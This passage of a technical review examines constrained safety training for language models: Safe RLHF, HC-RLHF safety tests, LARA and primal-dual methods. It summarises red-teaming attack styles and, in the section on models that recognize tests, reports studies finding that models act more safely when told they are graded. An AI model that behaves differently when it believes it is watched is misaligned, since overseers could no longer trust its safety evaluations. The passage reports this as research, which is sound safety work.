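This rule resembles the exponentiated gradient method of Agarwal and colleagues, which also adds the violation to a logarithm. Here, though, the violation is first multiplied by λ, because the rule is ordinary gradient ascent with ln λ as the variable. A small multiplier therefore changes slowly. With a steady excess of 2, λ needs 7 updates to rise from 1 to 2, but 63 to rise from 0.1 to 0.2. After a long period within the limit, the penalty could take a while to respond to new violations.

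### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Safe RLHF started with Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to imitate 52,000 examples of instruction following. This model suited the experiment because it gave both harmful and harmless responses to the same prompts. In each of three rounds, the team generated three to six responses per prompt with the latest model, had them annotated, trained new reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the policy again.

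Before the second and third rounds, the researchers also red-teamed the latest model, attacking it with prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and added the prompts that worked. Some asked the model to play a role, while others asked for the advantages of something harmful or dictated the form of the answer. In other cases, the refusal itself was harmful. For example, Beaver-v1 declined to name an ideal murder weapon but then discussed which weapons would suit which situation.

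The annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The team also had people and GPT-4 compare the models' responses in pairs, and converted the results into Elo scores, as used in chess. The table shows the gains from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3. The percentages are win rates calculated from those gains on the usual Elo scale.

| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
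|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +245 (80%) | +268 (82%) |
| People | +364 (89%) | +238 (80%) |

These are large improvements, but the evaluation was not independent. Dai and colleagues built the prompt set themselves from prompts they designed for the 14 harm categories, held-out prompts from public data sets, and 10% of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. The remaining red-team prompts were available for training, so Beaver-v3 had been trained on attacks by the same people in the same style. The annotators who judged the responses also came from the team's own project and applied the same harm categories. The figure of 2.45% therefore measures how well the model learned the team's standard on the kind of prompt the team used. It is weak evidence of how the model would handle new attackers, other kinds of harm or long conversations, since all the training used single exchanges.

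The helpfulness gains are also hard to interpret. According to *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), the study used the same red-teaming prompts to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness, which may inflate the helpfulness scores of safe models. A polite refusal can look like the most helpful response to a dangerous request, but this doesn't show that the model answers ordinary questions well. The harmlessness judgments also took helpfulness into account, since the instructions told GPT-4 to favor responses that followed the user's instructions and to expect more helpful information from responses that were already safe.

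### Fixed weights against the adaptive multiplier

To test whether the changing multiplier mattered, Dai and colleagues trained models on a fixed combination, R − ν · C, with seven values of ν: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Trying a set of fixed weights resembles grid search in fair classification. GPT-4 compared each model with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 5 or more improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the opposite. The moderate weights, 1 and 2, gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF.

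In theory, a fixed weight should be able to do just as well. If b is the weight on the KL penalty, the best policy for a fixed λ is

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((R(x, y) − λ · C(x, y))/b).

Nguyen and colleagues use a formula of this form for their fixed penalty, and it gives exactly one best policy for each λ. So if the adaptive multiplier settles at some value, training with that value from the start should lead to the same policy. Agarwal and colleagues likewise found that grid search nearly matched the full method on test data.

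Safe RLHF may have done better because the seven fixed weights missed the best value, or because a changing λ helps PPO, which doesn't find the best policy exactly. The KL penalty may also have differed, because the published formula for the fixed-weight score doesn't divide by 1 + ν. If those runs used the same β of 0.1, the KL penalty relative to the reward was 0.1 at ν = 10, compared with (1 + 10) × 0.05 = 0.55 in Safe RLHF at λ = 10. The models with high fixed weights would then have been freer to drift from their starting point, which could explain part of their poor results. The adaptive rule still had a practical benefit, since it found a good balance in one run, while the search over fixed weights took seven runs and did worse.

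### Later runs and comparisons

The 2023 results come from a small model that was already dated when the paper appeared, and more recent tests are less favorable. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), Peng, Guo and colleagues evaluated a released Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B and applied the method to Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows the share of responses each judge rated safe.

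| Model | Beaver cost model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B after instruction training | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B with Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% |

Safety improved greatly according to both judges, but GPT-4 still labeled about half of the responses unsafe after Safe RLHF. The two columns are not directly comparable, because GPT-4 rated responses to a different set of prompts, most of which came from another research group. For Llama-3.2-3B, the same cost model guided the training and produced the results in the table, so those results are probably too favorable. Average reward fell slightly in both cases, whereas the 2023 study had reported gains in helpfulness.

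*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) ran Safe RLHF on three newer models without the rounds of red-teaming. One baseline was Reward Soup, which trains one policy for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then averages their parameters with equal weights. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 10.

| Base model | Safe RLHF: helpful | Safe RLHF: harmless | Reward Soup: helpful | Reward Soup: harmless |
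|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.4 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 8.7 |

Reward Soup, which has no adaptive multiplier, was more harmless than Safe RLHF on all three models and more helpful on two. On Mistral-7B, Safe RLHF greatly reduced the model's helpfulness. These are mostly single runs, so small differences mean little, but the results don't support the idea that an adaptive multiplier always finds a better balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

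Liang and colleagues also asked 817 ordinary factual questions, which a model rarely has reason to refuse. GPT-4o rated each response from 0 (no refusal) to 1 (full refusal). Safe RLHF averaged 0.21, compared with 0.07 for a method that learns directly from preference pairs and 0.10 for their own method. Safe RLHF took 19 hours to train on eight H100 chips, while the direct method took one hour. When people ranked responses from four methods, Safe RLHF won 32% of its comparisons on helpfulness and 55% on harmlessness.

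Safe RLHF did better in another comparison. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that Safe RLHF beat the starting model 79.4% of the time on helpfulness and 76.5% on harmlessness, with an average cost of −2.97. But PPO trained on the reward alone also won 60.7% of the harmlessness comparisons and had an average cost of −0.57. Because training for helpfulness alone already met a cost limit of zero, that limit would have had little effect on the final model in that experiment, and λ would have shrunk toward zero. Only a stricter limit, such as the −3 of the later Beaver rounds, would have forced the policy to change.

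Helpfulness and harmlessness may rise together here because of the test prompts. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) found the same pattern and suggests that nearly all the test questions are safety-sensitive and that GPT-4 tends to rate safer responses as more helpful. If so, the two qualities are easier to balance here than they would be for a model that also has to answer ordinary questions about, say, medicines or locks.

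The released Beaver-v3 still outperformed the methods this paper proposes, which need less compute and include one that trains in under an hour. Beaver-v3 had three rounds of fresh annotation and red-teaming, which most later runs of Safe RLHF omit. This extra data may explain more of its success than the multiplier does, though no experiment separates their effects.

Researchers have also kept using the reward and cost models after moving on from the policies trained with them. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) uses them as judges, along with GPT-5.1, which replaces GPT-4. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them to train a model with only 70 million parameters. New methods that score well on these judges meet the standard of harm that 70 annotators applied in 2023, as the models learned it, including any mistakes they made in learning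 it.

### Safe RLHF and the fairness reduction, line by line

| Step | Fairness reduction | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's move | The oracle trains a new classifier to completion | A gradient update changes the policy slightly |
| Limits | At least two for each group | One, on the average cost |
| Measurement | Counts of decisions on the training examples | Moving average of cost-model scores on sampled responses |
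| Multiplier's move | Exponentiated gradient, with a bound B on the sum | Gradient ascent on ln λ, with no bound in the published rule |
| Data that set λ | Training examples | Training prompts |
| End of training | When neither player can gain more than ν | After three or four passes through the prompts |
| Result | Mixture of all the classifiers | Last iterate |

**Gradient steps replace the oracle.** The proof by Agarwal and colleagues requires the learner to give the best reply to λ in every round. A PPO update moves the policy only part of the way there before λ changes again. The fairness theory allows an oracle whose answer is within some τ of the best, but this helps little if τ is unknown. The formula for π_λ describes the best reply exactly, but computing its probabilities would require a sum over every possible response. The stopping test is also unavailable, because it compares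 the current policy with the best one.

The no-regret guarantee for exponentiated gradient also doesn't apply to Safe RLHF's multiplier rule, because the proof doesn't cover updates with the extra factor λ and requires the bound B on the multipliers.

Safe RLHF constrains one average harmfulness cost instead of a separate cost for each group. This average is easier to measure because it uses every response, so small groups don't need separate estimates. However, the limit doesn't protect any particular group of prompts, so very safe responses about cooking, for instance, can offset harmful ones about self-harm.

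The change also removes the assumption that the measured quantities lie between 0 and 1. Approval rates do, but cost and reward scores have no natural bounds. The number of rounds in the fairness theorem grows with the square of ρ, the largest possible violation, so raising ρ from 2 to 20 multiplies the number of rounds by 100. The bound on the violation also loosens, because the 1 in its term (1 + 2ν)/B is the range of the error rate and would become 10 if rewards ranged over 10 points.

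Feasibility is no longer guaranteed either, because a model that refuses everything meets a limit of −3 only if the cost model scores its refusals low enough.

Safe RLHF keeps only the last iterate, the policy from the end of training, but the fairness guarantee covers only the mixture of iterates. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) identifies this mismatch as a weakness of such methods and proposes a different update rule.

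**The prompts that train the policy also set λ.** Safe RLHF follows the original reduction in this, so the choice breaks no assumption in the theorems of Agarwal and colleagues. But their bound on the violation for new data depends on the flexibility of the model family, and it is unlikely to be useful for a network with seven billion parameters. Cotter and colleagues' later bound depends mainly on the number of multipliers, which is one here, but it requires separate data for updating the multipliers. Safe RLHF samples new responses throughout training, so it doesn't train on the same text repeatedly, as a classifier does. But the prompts repeat, and the policy can learn to be safe on those prompts in particular while λ falls.

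Both bounds also assume that new cases come from the same population as the training data. The team changed the mix of prompts in every round and wrote some to defeat the latest model, so the average cost on this mix may be higher or lower than the average on prompts from the model's eventual users.

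## High-confidence RLHF: a safety test on held-out prompts (2025)

Safe RLHF gives no useful bound on a model's average cost for prompts outside its training data. High-confidence RLHF (HC-RLHF) obtains one by testing the trained model on held-out prompts and discarding the model if it fails. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. The test comes from research on fair classifiers, some of it by the same people.

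### Seldonian algorithms

In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) proposed a requirement that applies to a learning algorithm as a whole:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is a random data set, a(D) is the model that algorithm a produces from it, and g is that model's constraint violation on the whole population. If δ is 0.05, at most 5% of the data sets the algorithm might receive lead it to return a model that breaks the limit. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels.

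A typical Seldonian algorithm trains a candidate model on one part of its data and uses the rest to compute an upper bound on the candidate's violation. If the bound is at most zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found".

The reduction of Agarwal and colleagues returns a classifier even when its theorem gives only a loose bound on the likely size of the fairness violation. Thomas and colleagues suggested using the reduction's bounds to reject unfair classifiers. HC-RLHF adds a similar rejection step to Safe RLHF.

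Most of the 2019 experiments concerned fairness. Thomas and colleagues used the entrance exam scores of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict their grades on a four-point scale. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades relative to women's by about 0.27 points. The Seldonian versions kept the difference within 0.03, under a limit of 0.05. In another test, the algorithms predicted whether a student's average would reach 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. The Seldonian classifiers broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials for every definition and amount of data. The reduction often returned unfair classifiers when it had little data, even for demographic parity, which it was built to enforce. But when data were scarce, the Seldonian algorithms sometimes had low accuracy or found no solution.

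*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), a preprint of the 2019 paper, traces the idea to the researchers' 2015 work on reinforcement learning for digital marketing, before they applied it to fairness. That work allowed only one constraint, that a new policy should not perform worse than a chosen baseline. The general framework came later, with fairness as its main example, and Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) extended it in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*. Metevier, Scott Niekum and Philip Thomas co-wrote both that paper and HC-RLHF.

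### How HC-RLHF trains and tests a model

The method has three steps:

1. Set aside some of the prompts for the safety test. The experiments used 4,000.
2. Train a policy on the other prompts under a cost limit that is deliberately too strict.
3. Generate responses to the test prompts, score them with the cost model, and accept the policy only if an upper bound on its average cost is within the real limit.

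The training step maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, as in Safe RLHF, but with the constraint

average cost + K · S ≤ τ,

where S is the standard deviation of the costs and τ is the real limit. The factor K is

K = 4 · t_B/√B + 2 · t_n/√n.

B is the number of responses in a training batch, and n is the number of test prompts. t_B and t_n come from Student's t distribution and are both about 1.28 for δ = 0.1. Chittepu and colleagues chose the multipliers 4 and 2, which have no theoretical basis, because they gave a good balance between safety and helpfulness.

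Suppose B is 128, n is 4,000, τ is 0 and the costs have a standard deviation of 4. K is then about 0.50, so the training target is an average cost of −2. The safety test adds a margin of only 1.28 × 4/√4,000 = 0.08, so any policy that averages −0.08 or lower on the test prompts would pass. The training target is much lower because the policy can look safer on its training prompts than it is, and a failed test wastes the whole run.

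The penalty on S also changes which responses the policy learns to avoid. If m is the average cost, the method replaces a response's cost C with

C + K · ((C − m)² − m²)/(2S),

so a response that is much more harmful than average gets an extra penalty. A much safer one does too, but with K = 0.5, a lower cost counts against a response only when it is already more than two standard deviations below the average.

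### What the guarantee covers

The theorem holds because HC-RLHF returns an unsafe policy only if the policy's true average cost is above τ while the upper bound is below it. The bound must then be lower than the true value, which happens with probability at most δ. The number of parameters in the model doesn't affect this guarantee, because the policy is fixed before the test prompts are used. In the two-data-set method of Cotter and colleagues, by contrast, the held-out data are used to adjust the multipliers throughout training, so the bound has to allow for every model those adjustments could produce.

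The probability covers all runs of the procedure, including those that return no policy. Suppose every candidate has a true cost just above the limit. About 10% of them would pass the test at δ = 0.1, so the procedure would satisfy its guarantee even though every policy the developer received would be unsafe. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) also points out that an algorithm can meet the requirement trivially by never returning a model.

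The theory counts "No Solution Found" as safe. This is reasonable for a lender who can keep using human loan officers. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a developer might go back to the base model, but that model may be more harmful than the rejected one.

The t-test also assumes that the average of the sampled costs follows a normal distribution. This is a good approximation for 4,000 prompts unless a few extreme costs dominate the average. Thomas and colleagues would call HC-RLHF quasi-Seldonian, their term for algorithms that rely on such approximations.

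Hoeffding's inequality avoids this assumption but requires costs to stay within a known range. With m test prompts, the upper bound is

average cost + range · √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

For 1,000 prompts, a range of 2 and 95% confidence, the Hoeffding margin is 2 × √(3.00/2,000) = 0.077. Halving it takes four times as many prompts. A cost model's scores have no natural range. If they can lie anywhere between −20 and 20, the margin for 1,000 prompts rises to 1.55, while the t-test's margin would be 0.21 if the standard deviation were 4. In an artificial hiring example, the Hoeffding version of Thomas and colleagues' algorithm needed about 300,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time, compared with 10,000 for the t-test version.

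A developer can also count harmful responses instead of averaging scores. If 3,000 independent trials produce none, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of harmful responses is about 0.1%, the value of p that solves (1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05. A model could pass this test and still produce about 1,000 harmful responses a day if it received a million similar prompts.

### The experiments

Chittepu and colleagues first trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to follow instructions, using the Alpaca data. They trained the reward and cost models on human judgments collected for Safe RLHF. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to compare the HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF versions on 100 new prompts.

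| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF wins | Ties | Safe RLHF wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

With only 100 prompts, the harmlessness advantage could be due to chance, but the helpfulness advantage probably isn't. It is odd that a stricter cost limit would make a model more helpful. One possible reason is that HC-RLHF used a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm than Safe RLHF, which seems to have kept PPO. The simpler algorithm generates two responses per prompt and scores each relative to the other. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the safety test from that of the stricter training limit, which a developer could add to Safe RLHF without adopting the rest of HC-RLHF.

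In another experiment, both methods trained Llama-3.2-3B under limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five on a large held-out set, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Each result comes from a single run.

To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran the method 30 times on the smallest model, with δ = 0.1, a limit of 0 and resampled training sets of 1,000. No run returned an unsafe policy. If the runs were independent, this would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the guaranteed maximum of 10%. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment didn't show that the test can reject an unsafe model. It mainly shows that training with the pessimistic limit produced policies well within the real limit.

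The limit of zero also means less than in Safe RLHF, because Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model on rankings alone, without the classification terms that fix the zero point. The test certifies an average score from this learned model, in which zero has no fixed relation to harm.

### LARA: adjusting the balance without retraining

When HC-RLHF rejects a model, the developer has to train another. Chittepu, Niekum and two colleagues proposed a cheaper approach in July 2026, in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. The method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only the multiplier λ. In its simplest form, the model generates 20 responses to each prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest value of

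reward − λ · cost.

Suppose that three of the responses have these scores:

| Response | Reward | Cost | λ = 0 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.8 | −1 |
| B | 2 | −3 | 2 | 3.8 | 8 |
| C | 0 | −6 | 0 | 3.6 | 12 |

The system returns A when λ is 0, B when it is 0.6 and C when it is 2.

To set λ, LARA minimizes the dual function, which is the best value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach for a given λ:

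β · E[log E[exp((reward − λ · cost)/β)]] + λτ.

The inner average is over responses from the unchanged model, and the outer average is over prompts. The function's slope at λ equals τ minus the average cost of the best policy for that λ. Because the function is convex, a larger λ never increases this cost, so binary search quickly finds the λ at which the average cost equals the limit τ. The calibration set contained 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. The researchers recalculated λ on 10,000 random resamples of this set, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile to be cautious. The next table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B.

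| Cost limit | λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5 | No solution | |

A limit of −3 had no effect, because choosing by reward alone already gave an average cost of −3.50. Near −4.5, λ rises steeply because the system can only choose among responses that the model generates, and few of them have a lower cost, so lowering the average much further would require training the model.

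This method resembles the per-group cut-offs that Delaney and colleagues fit to a finished classifier, since both adjust only a few numbers using separate data. LARA needs more computation to run, because it generates 20 responses for every answer and scores each one for reward and cost.

LARA's finite-sample theorem, which bounds the error in λ, guarantees much less than the experiments suggest. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, and β and the largest allowed λ are both 1, the theorem requires roughly 10 million responses per prompt before it guarantees anything. It also applies to an ideal policy, which choosing the best of 20 responses only approximates. For methods that steer the model one token at a time, LARA's multiplier is only a heuristic.

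In tests on 1,024 prompts, choosing the best of 20 responses with LARA's λ balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other methods that leave the model unchanged, but not as well as Safe RLHF. Changing λ had a clear effect on scores from the Beaver reward and cost models but hardly any on GPT-4o-mini's ratings. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o-mini's ratings not separating helpfulness from harmlessness well, since the two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. But the Beaver models come from the same research program as the data behind LARA's scores, so they may overstate the benefit.

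LARA has no final safety test. A developer could add one from HC-RLHF, using prompts that played no part in choosing λ.

### When the prompts change

Both methods assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. Suppose that 95% of test prompts are ordinary, with an average cost of −5, and 5% are risky, with an average cost of 2. The overall average is −4.65, which meets a limit of −4. If risky prompts later make up 20%, the average rises to −3.6 and breaks the limit, even though the model responds to each type as before. A larger test set from the original distribution would estimate the old average more precisely but would not account for this shift.

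Some fairness measures depend on the mix of people, just as average cost depends on the mix of prompts. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers a lending case in which the share of people who would repay changes within groups, but the repayers and defaulters in each group otherwise stay the same. Equalized odds still holds because it compares people with the same true label, but demographic parity does not, because approval rates depend on the share who would repay.

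Giguere and colleagues modify the safety test to account for changes in group proportions. Their bound uses the proportions expected after deployment, which the developer must know exactly or within a range (*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, 2022). Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) take a related approach in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, with guarantees that hold across a range of group compositions.

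The same idea would work for prompts. In the example, a developer could certify the model for any share of risky prompts up to one-seventh (about 14%), because the average cost stays at or below −4 in that range. This requires a separate bound for each type of prompt. With a standard deviation of 4, the t-test's 95% margin is 0.10 for the full set of 4,000 test prompts, but 0.47 for the risky prompts if there are only 200 of them.

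Reweighting old test results wouldn't help against users who deliberately reword their requests to get past the model's refusals, because they raise the average cost *within* a type, which those results can't reveal. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave it to future work. LARA's cautious choice of λ is intended to allow for mismatched prompts, but it doesn't remove the limit either, because resampling the calibration set shows only how much λ varies among prompts like those already in it.

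### Reusing the test

A developer whose model fails the test will probably change the model and test it again. If each new candidate is slightly unsafe and has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%, assuming independent results. Using fresh test prompts for each attempt doesn't solve this problem, because every attempt is another chance to pass by luck.

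The standard correction divides δ by the number of attempts. For ten attempts, each test would use δ = 0.01, which raises the margin in the earlier example only from 0.08 to 0.15. The developer can reuse the same 4,000 prompts if they plan the number of attempts in advance and learn only whether each model passed. If the developer reads the failed responses and trains on similar prompts, the next model depends on the test set in ways that the correction doesn't cover. *SNPL* (2025), a paper on choosing safe policies from data, warns that both data splitting and this kind of correction work poorly when there are many candidates and the data are noisy.

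### Models that can recognize a test

Unlike a fixed classifier, which gives the same answer to the same file whether or not anyone is checking it, a language model can respond to cues that it is being tested. This ability is called evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models. For every model, the classifiers distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC above 0.7 (0.5 would be chance). The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was being tested.

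A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 37 open models could tell test transcripts from real ones. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people. Several of the better models mostly recognized the format of benchmark questions. When the researchers varied format and purpose separately, the highest AUC fell to 0.62.

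They also gave 35 models the same harmful requests with different statements about the setting. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the unmodified requests, but only 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response. This difference of 4.8 percentage points is more than twice the Hoeffding margin for a rate measured on 3,000 prompts, which is 2.2 points at 95% confidence. A safety test could therefore underestimate harmful compliance by more than its stated margin of error if its prompts revealed that responses would be graded.

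Nayan and colleagues conclude that test scores overstate how safely models behave in use. Their results only partly support this, because compliance fell even further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said that the situation was real. For a few models, calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by up to 30 points. The models therefore responded to several kinds of context, not just to signs that they were being watched. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) likewise finds that different ways of thinking about a test affect behavior differently, and argues against judging a test's reliability by the overall amount of evaluation awareness.

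The theorem behind HC-RLHF requires only that responses in the test have the same distribution as responses in use. If the test prompts are a random sample of real traffic, with the same system instructions and tools, nothing in the model's input distinguishes the test from use, and the requirement holds until the traffic changes. HC-RLHF's test prompts came from a research data set, where single questions about harmful topics are far more common than in ordinary conversation.

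## Primal-dual training that must end in one language model (2025–2026)

A safety test such as HC-RLHF's does not make training more likely to produce a good model. The theorems for fair classification help little because they apply to mixtures of classifiers, not to the last iterate. In theory, language models mostly don't need a mixture, but primal-dual training, which alternates between updating the model and updating λ, can still swing back and forth across the limit and end with a model that violates it.

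### Mixtures in reinforcement learning

*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) adapts the fairness reduction of Agarwal and colleagues to sequences of decisions, such as those in driving. It replaces the classification algorithm with a reinforcement-learning algorithm and the error rate with a main cost. The result is an equal-weight mixture of policies, from which the system draws one at random and follows it from start to finish.

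Le and colleagues' algorithm learns only from recorded behavior, which makes the constraints harder to check. A lender can run a new classifier on old applications and count the approvals, but a new driving policy would reach situations that the old recordings don't contain. The algorithm therefore trains another model to predict how well each policy would meet the constraints.

In a car-racing game, Le and colleagues used about 1,500 recorded runs and limited both braking and distance from the center of the lane to 75% of an unconstrained driver's levels. The mixture braked too much in the first few rounds but then met both limits, and its main cost was comparable to that of a driver trained without constraints. A rival algorithm that trained a single policy for each of the same λ values did not satisfy the constraints acceptably, and small changes in λ had large effects on both its main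 cost and the constraints. Le and colleagues suggest that users who need one policy pick the best one in the mixture according to its predicted costs, but their theorem covers only the mixture.

Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, use the same kind of game to bring a policy's average measurements into a target set. After T rounds, the mixture's distance from the set exceeds the smallest possible distance by at most ε₀ + 2ε₁ plus a term that shrinks as 1/√T, where ε₀ is the reinforcement-learning algorithm's error and ε₁ is the error in measuring a policy's behavior. As with the inexact oracle in fair classification, extra rounds don't reduce these two errors.

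They tested the method on a simulated Mars rover that had to reach a goal while keeping the probability of hitting a rock below 20%. The method performed about as well as a primal-dual method that trains one policy, and it used a similar amount of experience. An ordinary limit therefore didn't require a mixture of policies in this test. The new method's main advantage was that it could handle other requirements, such as spreading the rover's visits widely over the map.

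The rover's policies had only 8,704 parameters each, so storing many of them was easy. A language model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so fifty versions would take up about 700 gigabytes.

### Merging several language models into one

A language model's outputs are already random, so a single language model can in principle match a mixture of several. Suppose model 1 always refuses a certain request and model 2 always answers it. Tossing a coin to choose between them has the same effect as using one model that refuses half the time.

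Language models generate text one token at a time, so the merged model must keep track of which original model the response so far resembles. If α_k is the weight of model k in the mixture, the probability of the next token is

Σ_k w_k · π_k(next token), with w_k proportional to α_k · π_k(tokens so far).

Suppose model 1 always begins with "I can't" and model 2 with "Sure, here's". After the token "I", the weight on model 1 becomes 1 and the response continues as a refusal. If the weights stayed fixed at one half each, averaging the models' probabilities would produce "I here's" a quarter of the time. For the same reason, Miryoosefi and colleagues draw one policy for a whole episode. A rover that keeps switching between passing a rock on the left and on the right may hit it, even if both routes are safe.

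Merging also lowers the KL penalty or leaves it unchanged, because KL divergence is convex. For example, if the reference model refuses half the time, a model that always refuses and one that always answers each have a divergence of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 from it. Their equal mixture has a divergence of zero, and its reward and cost are the averages of theirs.

Using the merged model directly requires running every original model for every response. A developer could avoid this by training one new network to imitate samples from the mixture, but the new network's constraint violation would depend on how well it imitates them.

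Averaging the networks' parameters does not produce the mixture. Suppose a toy model has two parameters, a and b, and gives a harmful answer with probability σ(a · b). This probability is σ(−4), or 1.8%, both when a = 2 and b = −2 and when a = −2 and b = 2. But averaging these two models gives a = b = 0, and the resulting model gives a harmful answer half the time. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* that averaging trained models does not guarantee that the constraint holds. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point are often similar enough to average well, as Reward Soup's results against Safe RLHF suggest, but a developer still has to measure the averaged model's harmfulness.

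### One best policy for each λ

With a KL penalty, the constrained problem has a solution that requires no mixture at all. For a single prompt and a fixed λ, let s(y) = r(y) − λ · c(y) be the combined score of response y. The learner maximizes

Σ_y π(y) · s(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The best policy is the one given earlier for Safe RLHF. With the factor Z that makes its probabilities sum to 1, it is

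π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(s(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(s(y)/β).

To prove this, take logarithms, which gives s(y) = β · log(π_λ(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. Substituting this into the learner's objective turns it into

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the unique best policy is π_λ.

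*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that the constrained problem also has no duality gap if some policy meets every limit with room to spare. For the right λ, the learner's best reply is therefore the solution of the constrained problem. In the classification examples, by contrast, the best reply could be a classifier that broke the limit.

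Suppose there is one prompt and two possible responses:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50% | 0 | −1 |
| Harmful answer | 50% | 2 | 1 |

If p is the probability of the harmful answer, the average cost is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. A limit of −0.5 therefore allows the harmful answer at most 25% of the time. The combined scores are λ for the refusal and 2 − λ for the harmful answer, so the best policy has

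p = σ((2 − 2λ)/β).

At β = 1, a harmful share of 25% requires 2 − 2λ = ln(1/3) ≈ −1.10, so a single policy trained at λ ≈ 1.55 meets the limit exactly.

A weaker KL penalty makes this policy harder to find. The next table shows the harmful share for different values of β.

| λ | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 55% | 88% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | Any share |
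| 1.1 | 45% | 12% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| 1.55 | 25% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 0% |

With β = 0.01, λ ≈ 1.0055 gives the target harmful share of 25%, and lowering λ to 0.9955 raises the share to 71%. As β goes to zero, the policy flips from always harmful to never harmful at λ = 1, and no value of λ selects 25%. The learner is then in the same position as one choosing between two classifiers. This resembles the sensitivity Le and colleagues observed, since the policies in their mixture always take the action with the lowest predicted cost.

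Having many prompts also helps because, even with β = 0, different prompts would usually flip at different values of λ. With 1,000 equally common prompts like this one, each flip would change the average cost by only 0.002, so some λ would bring that average very close to the limit. The average could still make large jumps if many prompts have nearly the same balance of reward and cost.

### Networks that miss the ideal policy

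The formula for π_λ assumes that training can set every response's probability freely. A real network has a finite number of parameters, shared across all prompts, and training may stop before it reaches the best values for them.

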